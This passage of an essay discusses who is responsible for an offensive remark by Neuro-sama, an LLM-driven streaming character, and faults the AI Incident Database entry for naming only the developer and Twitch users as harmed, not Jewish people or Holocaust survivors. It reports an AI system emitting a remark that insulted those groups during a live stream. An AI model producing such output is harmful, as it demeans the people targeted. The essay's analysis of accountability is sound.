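Vedal's best defence is that nobody can fully control what an LLM writes, and that he was an independent programmer whose audience had grown very quickly. Hu and Freeman make a similar point about creators' limited control, and quote a viewer who said Vedal had received death threats over the character's behaviour. Nothing he did could justify threats. But if he could not predict what the character would say, he had good reason to delay the speech or test it for longer before going live. He can be responsible for the remark without having intended it or agreed with it.

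The AI Incident Database lists Vedal as the developer and deployer of Neuro-sama, and names only him and Twitch users as harmed parties. Vedal did lose two weeks of streaming, but that doesn't make him less responsible. The entry doesn't mention Jewish people or Holocaust survivors, whom the remark insulted most directly, although the database's entry for *Nothing, Forever* includes transgender and LGBTQ communities among those harmed.
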